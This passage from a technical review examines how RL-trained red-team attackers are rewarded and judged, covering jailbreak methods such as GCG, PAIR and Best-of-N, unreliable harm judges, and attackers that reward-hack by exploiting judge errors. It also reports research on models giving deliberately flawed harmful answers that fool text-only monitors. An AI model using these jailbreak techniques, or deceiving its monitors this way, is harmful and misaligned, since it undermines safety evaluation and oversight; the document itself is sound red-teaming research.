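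In practice the gains can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in speed, although the rewards were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. In Gao and colleagues' maths experiments, rewarding differences between neighbouring step scores stopped the padding, but accuracy reached only 30.7%, against 30.6% without any step scores. Combining the differences with a cap on high scores brought it to 31.4%. (Their differences run the other way, each step's score minus the next one's, and add up to the score of the opening step. This limits what padding can earn but doesn't strictly leave the best policy unchanged.)

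Another difficulty is that, in policy-gradient training, rewarding each change in score may not change the gap in credit between two possible messages. Suppose the algorithm credits each message with all the reward that comes after it. With these increments, that credit is the final score minus the score just before the message. If the second answer scored 0.5, a third message that leads to a final score of 1.0 gets a credit of 0.5, and one that leads to 0 gets −0.5. With a single final reward, the credits would be 1.0 and 0. The gap is 1.0 either way, because increments subtract the same 0.5 from both credits.

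On average, increments push this kind of attacker in exactly the same direction as one final score. They can make training less noisy, but they don't supply the missing signal when the attacker never succeeds. They make no difference to a version of GRPO that adds up the rewards of a whole conversation, because the total is the final score.

Algorithms with a critic may benefit more. According to Bahrpeyma, in Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, adding a potential has exactly the same effect on the updates as starting those estimates at the potential. A good potential therefore works like better starting estimates for the critic. The equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably improved learning.

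### Which attacker rewards have this form?

PPO's critic assigns credit as differences in predicted reward, so these credits have the same structure, although they come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Increments in a streaming classifier's prefix score also have this structure, as long as the first one is measured from 0 rather than from the first prefix score, which the attacker's message can influence.

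Most of the rewards that researchers have given attackers aren't differences of potentials. Liu and colleagues describe the format and intent bonuses in their self-play game as reward shaping, but these bonuses don't cancel out, so an attacker can earn them whether or not the target does anything harmful. The comparison score in *Learning to Inject* isn't a difference of potentials either, though its changing weight limits how much it can distort the result.

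Splitting a final score among tokens is a separate case, which Bahrpeyma classes as redistribution. It leaves each text's total reward unchanged. The 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it directly, so each method needs its own proof, such as the one Cao and colleagues give for Shapley values. Belaire and colleagues' token credits have no such proof, and they don't cancel out along the message either.

### The Amii study: graded or all-or-nothing?

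The most direct comparison of frequent and final rewards in red teaming is *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, by Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). They attacked four small open models. They trained a small network, not a language model, to choose how to rewrite an attack template, and a separate language model did the rewriting.

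The reward depends on how similar the target's answer is to a reference answer from a model with no safety training. The dense reward is the similarity itself, between 0 and 1. The sparse reward is 1 if the similarity is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Both are given at every step, so the study compares graded reward with all-or-nothing reward and doesn't test frequent reward against one final score.

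The success rates below are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Target | Before rewriting | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

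Dense reward scores about four points higher on the two Llama models, but the intervals overlap. Sparse reward scores 17 and 10 points higher on the other two models, and those intervals are well separated. Averaged over the four targets, sparse reward scores 46.5% and dense reward scores 42.0%.

Neither dense rewards nor longer episodes consistently drove success across the four targets, although the abstract calls them the primary driver. Longer episodes helped against the Llama models, but the shortest worked best against Qwen, and length made little difference against Tiny-aya.

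Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse reward struggles against models that refuse more, because the attacker too often earns nothing. That is plausible in principle, but it doesn't fit the table very well. Before any rewriting, attacks on Qwen succeeded less often than attacks on the larger Llama model, yet sparse reward did far better on Qwen. (The baseline figures are imprecise, so this isn't a strong objection.)

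The better evidence for dense reward comes from a second experiment, in which a guard model screened both the prompts and the answers. Dense reward beat sparse reward in every pairing of target and guard. Successes should be rarest in this setting, so a graded signal should be most useful here. However, the team cut these runs to 10,000 steps because of their cost. A reward that speeds up early progress would do better in a short run even if it did worse in a longer one, so the result is stronger evidence that dense reward helps early in training than that it produces a better final attacker.

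### What counted as success

In the Amii study, an answer counts as a success if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.7 and it contains no stock refusal phrase. The sparse reward uses nearly the same rule, and the appendix's formula for it, which also checks for refusal phrases, is practically identical. The sparse attacker therefore trained on almost exactly the measure later used to evaluate it, which may partly explain its lead on Qwen and Tiny-aya.

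A response can also be similar to the reference without being harmful. According to a footnote, some reference answers may themselves contain refusals, which could inflate the success rates. In the one attack the paper documents step by step, a flat refusal had a similarity of 0.35, so the attacker received some dense reward for it. A later attempt reached 0.78 and still failed.

The two definitions of the dense reward also disagree. The main text describes an average over several harmful questions, while the appendix gives the highest similarity among them, divided by the length of the episode. The difference could matter a lot. Suppose the attacker tries one template on 20 questions:

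| Template | Similarities | Average | Highest | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works once | One at 0.95, nineteen at 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Works every time | Twenty at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

Rewarding an attacker for its average score favors the template that always works, while rewarding it for its highest score favors the template that worked once. If the appendix describes what the team ran, dense reward may have done worse on Qwen and Tiny-aya because it rewarded the wrong behavior, not because graded rewards are worse. Dividing by the episode length also makes the dense reward smaller than the sparse one, which can itself change how fast an attacker learns.

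The study also tested two other changes to the reward. A large one-off bonus for reaching a fixed similarity threshold brought no measurable gain. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step made results worse, most of all against Qwen. If every episode runs for the same number of steps, this subtraction lowers every policy's total equally and can't change which policy is best. This is another change that is harmless in theory but still affected training.

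### Harm scores before the last turn

Rewarding every turn for its harm score assumes that a useful early turn already looks somewhat harmful. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked this by plotting average scores over the course of conversations. In successful attacks, the harm score stayed low until it jumped at the last turn, so the earlier scores were little help in identifying which messages had helped the attack succeed.

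Their set-up probably causes part of this pattern, because it ends a conversation as soon as an answer passes the threshold for success, so every earlier answer must have scored below it. The scores could still have climbed gradually towards the threshold, but they didn't. A turn-level reward like Bullwinkel and colleagues' would therefore give the early messages almost nothing. So would a reward for each increase in harm score, which would go almost entirely to the last message.

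Another measurement, the similarity in topic between the target's answers and the harmful goal, did rise steadily in successful conversations but not in failed ones. This is a correlation, and an answer can be close in topic without helping anyone do harm.

In an experiment that comes closer to measuring a turn's real effect, Xiong and colleagues inserted an extra message at the start or in the middle of 50 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, replayed each conversation, and scored the final answer. Messages that drew moderately harmful answers on their own raised the final score above the original conversation's. Messages at the top of the scale, which the target had refused outright, lowered it well below the original. Because the target generated new answers in each replay, the test captures a change in its behaviour, which masking a token while keeping the answer fixed can't do. The test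 shows the average effect of a type of message and doesn't assign credit to individual messages.

### Outcome reward against process reward

Xiong and colleagues trained attackers to hold conversations of up to five turns. Their baseline attacker received only the harm score of the final answer as its reward. TROJail adds two process rewards, which score intermediate turns. One is the harm score of each answer, or zero if the target refuses. The other measures closeness in topic to the goal and gives later turns more weight. Both score the level at each turn rather than the change from the previous turn, so the guarantee from potential-based shaping doesn't apply, but they carry much less weight than the outcome reward. For a third attacker, the process reward came from a model trained on the outcomes.

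A goal counts as a success if at least one of three attempts works. Averaged over three test sets, the success rates were:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 79.2% | 92.1% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| Final answer and learned process reward | 71.1% | 93.1% | 76.8% | 93.7% | 83.7% |
| Final answer and TROJail's process rewards | 80.6% | 92.3% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 86.2% |

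Training on the final score alone beat the best earlier method, which averaged 73.1% in the comparison. OpenAI also relied on an outcome reward to train GPT-Red. TROJail's process rewards added about five points on average, but nearly two thirds of that gain came from Gemma. They made little difference on Llama and Qwen, and the learned process reward lowered results on Llama by eight points. The comparison doesn't report variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

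The gain on Gemma is large enough to take seriously. Xiong and colleagues tested the two process rewards separately on that target. Adding the turn-by-turn harm score raised success from 65.4% to 75.5%, while adding closeness in topic raised it to only 70.4%. This is odd because they had chosen closeness in topic for its steady growth and had judged the harm score a poor guide to intermediate turns.

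The paper attributes the effect of the harm term to its treatment of refusals. But a refusal would normally get a harm score near zero anyway, so setting its reward to zero changes little. At the last turn the term repeats the outcome reward, so part of the benefit may come from giving the final answer more weight. Part may also come from rewarding partly harmful answers at earlier turns, which the insertion experiment suggests are useful. A control run with extra weight on the final score would help separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

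The same classifier supplied the training reward and determined which attacks succeeded. Xiong and colleagues rescored some attacks with three other judges, and TROJail still outperformed three earlier methods. But they left the outcome-only attacker out of that check, so it is unknown whether process rewards would still have an advantage under a different judge.

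## How accurate are harm scores on the outputs of attacks?

A judge gives a false positive when it counts a harmless answer as a successful attack. This inflates the success rate and, during training, rewards the attacker for an attack that failed. If the judge misses a harmful answer, which is a false negative, a successful attack earns no reward. Developers usually report that their judges agree well with people, but they often test the judges on answers unlike the ones that attacks produce.

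In three studies, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% to 90%, depending on the answers it was tested on. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports 90% on 596 answers from HarmBench's own validation set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports 88% on 400 answers to five attacks. On two sets where guessing would have scored 50%, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% for answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests and 58% for a similar set from a larger Gemma model.

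### The Coin Flip study

Schwinn and colleagues picked 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and attacked four open models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several answers.
- GCG searches for a string of extra tokens that makes the target more likely to start by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but follows a judge's harm scores.
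- PAIR has a language model revise the request after each response.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored every answer between 0 and 1, and people labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5, because labelling the rest would have spent most of the budget on plain refusals. The labellers rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any answer rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

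The team then tested four other judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. To compare attacks and targets, they used 2,746 of the labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each attack-target pair. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. The paper gives the overall average as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption.

A badly chosen threshold might explain low accuracy, so the team also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Even at 0.64, the harmless answer gets the higher score in about a third of pairs. A low AUROC is a bigger problem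 for training than low accuracy, because an attacker learns from which answers score higher.

Judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. It was slightly lower on answers from smaller models and differed widely between individual requests. The effect of the attack also depended on the target. Answers to direct prompting were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama-3.1-8B, but were easier when they came from the larger Gemma model. A judge's error rate on one pairing of attack and target is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, and an attack can appear more successful than others just because the judge makes more mistakes on its outputs.

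### Only flagged answers

The near-random accuracy depends heavily on how the team chose the answers. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 answers are plain refusals, which a judge always classifies correctly. StrongREJECT flagged the other 100, half of which are harmful, and the judge does no better than guessing on these. Its accuracy over all 1,000 answers is 95%, but only half of its "harmful" verdicts are correct. Accuracy on the flagged answers matters more for training because those are the answers that earn reward.

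The filter also makes the test harder than a random sample of non-refusals would be, because every harmless answer that passed it had already fooled one judge. Mu tested six judges on 330 non-refusals from GPT-4o mini without a filter of this kind. The best was JADES, which breaks each request into sub-questions and grades the answer on each one. It reached 95% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, reached 86%, but only 65% of its "harmful" verdicts were correct. (Only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%.)

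Judges can therefore do much better than a coin flip on answers that aren't refusals. One weakness of Mu's result, which the paper acknowledges, is that each of its two datasets came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges.

The Coin Flip paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers in its own labels, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of answers fell with each step up the scale from 1 to 5. The two lowest ratings, which count as harmless, must therefore make up at least 40% of the answers, so 22% is too low. If the counts are right, people rejected 78% of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. That figure depends on the paper's mix of attacks and targets, so it isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT.

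The ratings measure compliance rather than danger, because under the labelling rules, instructions that would fail in practice still count as harmful if the target was trying to comply. The study also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers below the cutoff. The study covers only one benchmark and no multi-turn attacks.

### Does more optimisation bring more harm?

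Schwinn and colleagues tracked several attacks during optimisation and found no steady rise in human-rated harm. Judge scores didn't rise consistently either, and the attacks' outputs didn't get easier to classify.

This measurement covers only the answers that the filter flags. If an attack raised the share of flagged answers from one in a thousand to one in ten but their average harm stayed the same, the measurement would show no change. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly break down a model's refusals and don't make the content more harmful after that.

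*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trained an attacker to raise StrongREJECT's score, then had one author label a sample of answers that scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Automatic judging overestimated success by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 15% into a reported 47%. After correction for these errors, the trained attacker still clearly beat the same model before training. Training on an imperfect judge's scores can evidently make an attacker cause more real harm, but the evidence on how much more is thin because only one author labelled the answers.

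### How errors add up over repeated attempts

As in Belaire and colleagues' 30-answer conversations, a judge's false positives add up when one flagged answer is enough for success. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, each independently, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a false success:

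| False-positive rate | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 5.8% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The bottom row uses the lowest false-positive rate of any judge in Mu's test on 400 answers. The real risk is usually lower than the figures in the table, because many failed attempts end in plain refusals, which judges rarely flag, and a judge that correctly rejects one answer will probably reject similar ones. But when an attack makes thousands of varied attempts at a goal, one mistake by the judge is enough to produce a false success.

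Of the five attacks, Best-of-N is the most prone to false positives. In one of the Coin Flip comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

Even with a perfect judge, success rates are hard to compare when attacks get different numbers of attempts, because more attempts bring more successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing such rates to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. They also distinguish the judge's verdict from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's decision on whether an answer breaks a policy. A success rate is useful only as an estimate of how often attacks meet that criterion.

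### Correcting for precision

The simplest correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge labels 60% of outputs harmful and half of those labels are correct, the corrected rate is 30%.

This is too harsh when the judge has flagged several answers for the same goal, since only one of them needs to be harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* therefore uses the number of flagged answers $K_z$ for each goal $z$. With $B$ goals and an estimated precision $\hat p$, the corrected rate is

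$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\big]$$

Suppose a judge with 40% precision scores answers to 100 goals. It flags one answer for each of 50 goals, five answers for each of another 30, and none for the rest, so the reported success rate is 80%. To correct for the judge's precision, a goal with one flagged answer counts as 0.4 of a success, and a goal with five counts as $1-0.6^5 = 0.92$. The corrected rate is 48%, whereas multiplying the reported rate by the precision would give 32%.

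One of the Coin Flip study's remedies relies on the same reasoning. It keeps collecting flagged answers for a goal instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, one flagged answer is probably a mistake, but ten have a 92% chance of including a harmful one. Both calculations assume independent errors. If the ten answers are near-copies of each other, the judge has probably made the same mistake on all of them, and the chance that any is harmful stays close to 22%.

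Neither correction can recover the harm that a judge misses. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models that had instructions to act as judges. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and the last two columns follow from Gao's precision and recall:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers judged harmful | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
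| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Human labelers marked about 45% of the answers as harmful. The correction works well for the classifier but makes the other three judges less accurate. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three small models, so better wording might improve their recall.

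A more careful evaluation can have the same problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automatic evaluators against 600 human labels and found a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The evaluators missed a third of the harmful answers about biology. With these overall rates, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 39%, and multiplying by precision would lower it to 38%. If both error rates are known, a better correction is

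$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. This recovers the 50%.

Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. With the same two error rates, precision is 97% when half of all answers are harmful, 64% when 5% are, and 25% when 1% are. At the start of training, an attacker may get harmful answers only 1% of the time, and three out of four rewards would then be mistakes.

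*ATTCK-R* (2026) uses one judge both to guide its attacker and to count successes. It estimates that the judge has a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 15%, and concludes that its success rates are accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. With those error rates, however, the two kinds of error cancel out that closely only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. A true rate of 10% would be measured as 19%, and a true rate of 90% as 78%.

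### When judges agree

Using several judges seems like an obvious safeguard. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score. If a fraction $p$ of the judges call an answer harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p\log_2 p$ counts as 0 when $p = 0$. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19, and a tie scores 0.

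High agreement among the judges didn't reliably mean that they were right. On several requests they were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. The judges tended to fail on the same answers. Three of them had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have been as accurate on those answers as they were overall.

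The team released two datasets in response. JudgeStressTest, which is meant for testing new judges, contains 971 answers that at most one judge classified correctly. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. An evaluation limited to these requests would also leave out the topics where judges fail, and at 70% accuracy the judges still misclassify 30% of answers on average.

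### Calibration

Many harm rewards use a guard's probability instead of its verdict, so the guard's calibration also matters. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

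Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in group $m$. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 98% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence, and that 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 23 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 23 = 18.4%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues, who found that guards' confidence bunches near 100%, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. When the guards classified answers, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4% for the best guard to 28.0% for the worst, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On responses to attacks, Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% for answers from a Qwen model and 39.4% for answers from Zephyr. The same harm score can therefore correspond to different probabilities of harm depending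 on which model is attacked.

A guard model can classify harm accurately and still be poorly calibrated. On attack prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Even a well-calibrated guard may not provide a useful reward. If half the answers in a set were harmful, a guard that scored every answer 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but the attacker would learn nothing from its scores.

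### Why calibration matters more for token credit

Masking credits a token with the drop in harm score when that token is hidden, so the flat ends of the guard's probability curve distort the credit. If hiding a token reduces the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits from 8 to 6, the harm score drops by only 0.002. If hiding another token reduces the gap from 1 to −1, the score drops by 0.46. The gap shrinks by 2 in both cases, but the second token gets over 200 times as much credit.

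Overconfidence makes this distortion worse. Imagine a guard whose logit gaps are all three times too large:

| Logit gap with the token | Without it | Credit from the raw score | Credit after dividing the gaps by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.054 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The raw score gives the first token about a 25th of the credit it should, and the second almost three times the credit it should. The error is much smaller for the whole message. At a gap of 8, the raw score is 0.9997 and the corrected score is 0.94.

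Temperature scaling divides a guard's logits by a constant, which developers choose by testing the guard on labelled examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that it reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on answers from 22.7% to 19.4%, but for the guard that was best calibrated to begin with, it increased ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. Scaling also can't change which of two answers scores higher, so it wouldn't raise the low AUROCs in the Coin Flip study.

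Even a perfectly calibrated guard can give a word very little credit. If a message is clearly harmful with or without the word, both probabilities should be close to 1, so their difference is close to 0. Using the difference in logits as the reward would avoid the flat ends of the sigmoid, but a few extreme logits could then dominate training. No published study appears to have compared these two rewards for token credit in red teaming.

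In another experiment relevant to masking, Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced answers with a single space and asked three versions of Llama Guard to classify the empty answer. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts but only 16.4% after unsafe ones, so an attacker could have received a harm score of about 0.84 for an answer with no content.

This complicates the fixed-answer problem in Belaire and colleagues' method. Masking a word in the attacker's message could noticeably change the guard's score for the same answer, so words may get more credit than they would from a guard that judged only the answer. The extra credit would go to words that make the message look harmful. Their formula also subtracts the message's own harm score, which would partly cancel this effect.

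### Judges that respond to style

A judge can miss the harm in an answer when only the answer's style changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes in style raised one judge's false-negative rate by as much as 0.24, meaning it missed up to 24 more of every 100 harmful answers.

Gao took answers that judges had correctly flagged as harmful and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Adding a sentence of refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from the three small language models, but only 0.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier. Two annotators checked 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed. All 80 were still harmful, although the refusal had misled one annotator in two cases.

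The HarmBench classifier resisted changes in wording, but a gradient-based search for extra tokens reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. A target wouldn't produce such tokens by chance, so the weakness to refusals probably matters more for ordinary scoring. Some targets apologise and then comply, and a judge with this weakness would score their responses as safe.

### Harmful-sounding but useless answers

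A judge may also mistake a threatening tone for dangerous content. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the target had made up the harmful-looking content.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether judges detect false information in harmful answers. They started with 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, and gradually replaced the facts with misinformation while keeping the malicious tone. They scored the results with five sets of judging instructions, each run on four language models. When no factual content remained, 13 of the 20 combinations still flagged more than 80% of the answers. With one set of instructions, every model flagged at least 98%.

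As the judge, Qwen2.5-32B flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of these empty answers, depending on the instructions. A low share doesn't prove that a judge is good, since one that flags nothing would also score 0%.

Yan and colleagues call these flags false positives, but most would have counted as correct in the Coin Flip study, which labelled outputs for compliance. The right label depends on the purpose of the test. Compliance is a reasonable measure of whether a model's refusals hold, but an attack's output has to work to do damage, so a reward based on compliance will overestimate how much damage the attack could do.

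Yan and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of the underlying facts with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and three other models averaged between 41% and 62%, although attacks could get models of that period to respond to nearly every request on a standard list. Newer models probably know more, so a larger share of their harmful answers may be usable.

Useless answers from more capable models can also be harder to detect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate errors, and that more capable models do this more convincingly. These answers fooled every text-only monitor tested, but probes on the models' internal activations could detect the deception. An attacker rewarded by one of the text-only monitors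 could earn a high score even though the target's answer was useless.

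## How can an attacker earn reward without causing harm?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A red-teaming attacker is supposed to find real weaknesses in the target, so it is hacking its reward if its harm score rises but it finds no more of them.

An attacker can earn reward without causing harm in two ways. The judge may misapply its own rules, such as by labeling a harmless answer "unsafe". Or the judge may apply its rules correctly, but the reward measures the wrong thing. For example, if the attacker puts dangerous instructions in its message and asks for a translation, the answer contains dangerous instructions, but the target has revealed nothing new. A more accurate judge would stop flagging harmless answers, but it would still give the translation a high score.

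A rising reward curve looks the same whether the judge is misapplying its rules or the reward is badly designed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the general point that symptoms alone don't identify how a measure has failed. A simple test is to have people apply the judge's rules to a sample of rewarded answers. If they disagree with the judge's verdicts, the judge is at fault. If they agree but the attacks are useless, the reward design is at fault.

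### Finding the judge's false positives

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) explains that false positives matter in training because an agent that maximises reward can seek out the situations that the reward model misclassifies. In its navigation experiment, some reward models had wrongly learned to reward continuing past the goal.

Suppose one style of message gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, while another gets a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each flagged answer, the second style earns six times as much, so training favours it. This can happen even if the judge's average error rate is very low, because the reward depends on its error rate on the messages that the attacker ends up writing.

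There is some evidence that trained attackers earn reward without causing harm. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reported reward hacking with a hate-speech classifier. The attacker trained on StrongREJECT's scores had many false successes, although it also caused more real harm than before training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) acknowledges the risk for its own attacker but reports that human ratings substantially agreed with the automatic scores, so that attacker probably learned mostly real attacks. The paper also used a second automatic judge, which is weaker evidence because judges often fail on the same answers.

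The best measurements of what happens as training continues come from outside red teaming. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the formula

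$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. By $d = 5$ it is down to 0.98, and at $d = 7.4$ all the improvement is gone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where the proxy's score rises and the true reward falls.

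Larger proxies and more training data improved gold scores, but a KL penalty, which most attackers are also trained with, did not. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. For an attacker, the penalty may therefore limit the damage from a faulty judge without making the reward more accurate.

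The same paper explains why some errors are worse than others. If a proxy's score is the true score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the gain in the proxy's score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but the true score still rises with the proxy score. For the true score to fall, there must be a different kind of error, such as a consistent mistake that the model can learn to exploit. A judge that reliably flags one type of harmless answer as harmful may therefore do more damage than one that makes just as many mistakes at random.

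No published study appears to have plotted human-rated harm against training time for a red-team attacker, so it is unknown whether harm would peak during training, or when.

### Getting the target to repeat harmful content

In the translation example, the attacker supplies the harmful content and the target only changes its form. OpenAI rejected such messages when training GPT-Red, which is a strong hint that an attacker could earn reward this way. But its paper doesn't say whether the attacker had actually tried this, so the route is best treated as a prediction.

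The risk is highest when the reward depends on a particular harmful text that the attacker can copy, as in Du and colleagues' method. A rubric that grades only the answer has a similar weakness, because copied instructions are as specific and correct as original ones.

If the judge also reads the attacker's message, it may flag that text instead of the target's reply, as SISL warned, so the attacker may earn reward even when the target repeats nothing. This is a mistake by the judge, but when the judge correctly flags an answer that the target copied from the attacker, the fault is in how the reward is defined.

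### Harm unrelated to the goal

A general harm classifier doesn't check whether an answer is the one the attacker was told to get. In their jailbreak experiments, Beutel and colleagues gave attackers thousands of different goals, each with a criterion that a language model had written for it. They then measured success against GPT-4 Turbo in two ways, with a general moderation classifier and with the criterion for each goal:

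| Attacker's reward | Success by classifier | Success by goal's criterion | Variety of attacks (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 1% | not reported | 0.24 |
| Classifier only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Classifier and novelty bonus | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Classifier, criterion and similarity to an example | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |

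The attacker trained on the classifier alone succeeded 96% of the time by that measure but never achieved its assigned goal. This is the clearest observed case of harm unrelated to the goal. The answers may have been harmful, and a developer would want to know about them, but they should not count as successes for the assigned goals.

Adding the criterion helped less than one might expect. The reward averaged the two scores, and the attackers often optimized for the classifier's score and largely ignored the criterion. Beutel and colleagues *multiplied* the other parts of the reward, such as similarity and variety, so that the attacker wouldn't neglect any of them.

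Criteria worked better for prompt injection, where they were the only measure of success. There, training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the method. The same type of grader determined both the reward and the success rate, so some of the increase may come from exploiting the grader's mistakes. Beutel and colleagues call this exploitation an open problem, though they saw anecdotal signs that narrower criteria reduce it.

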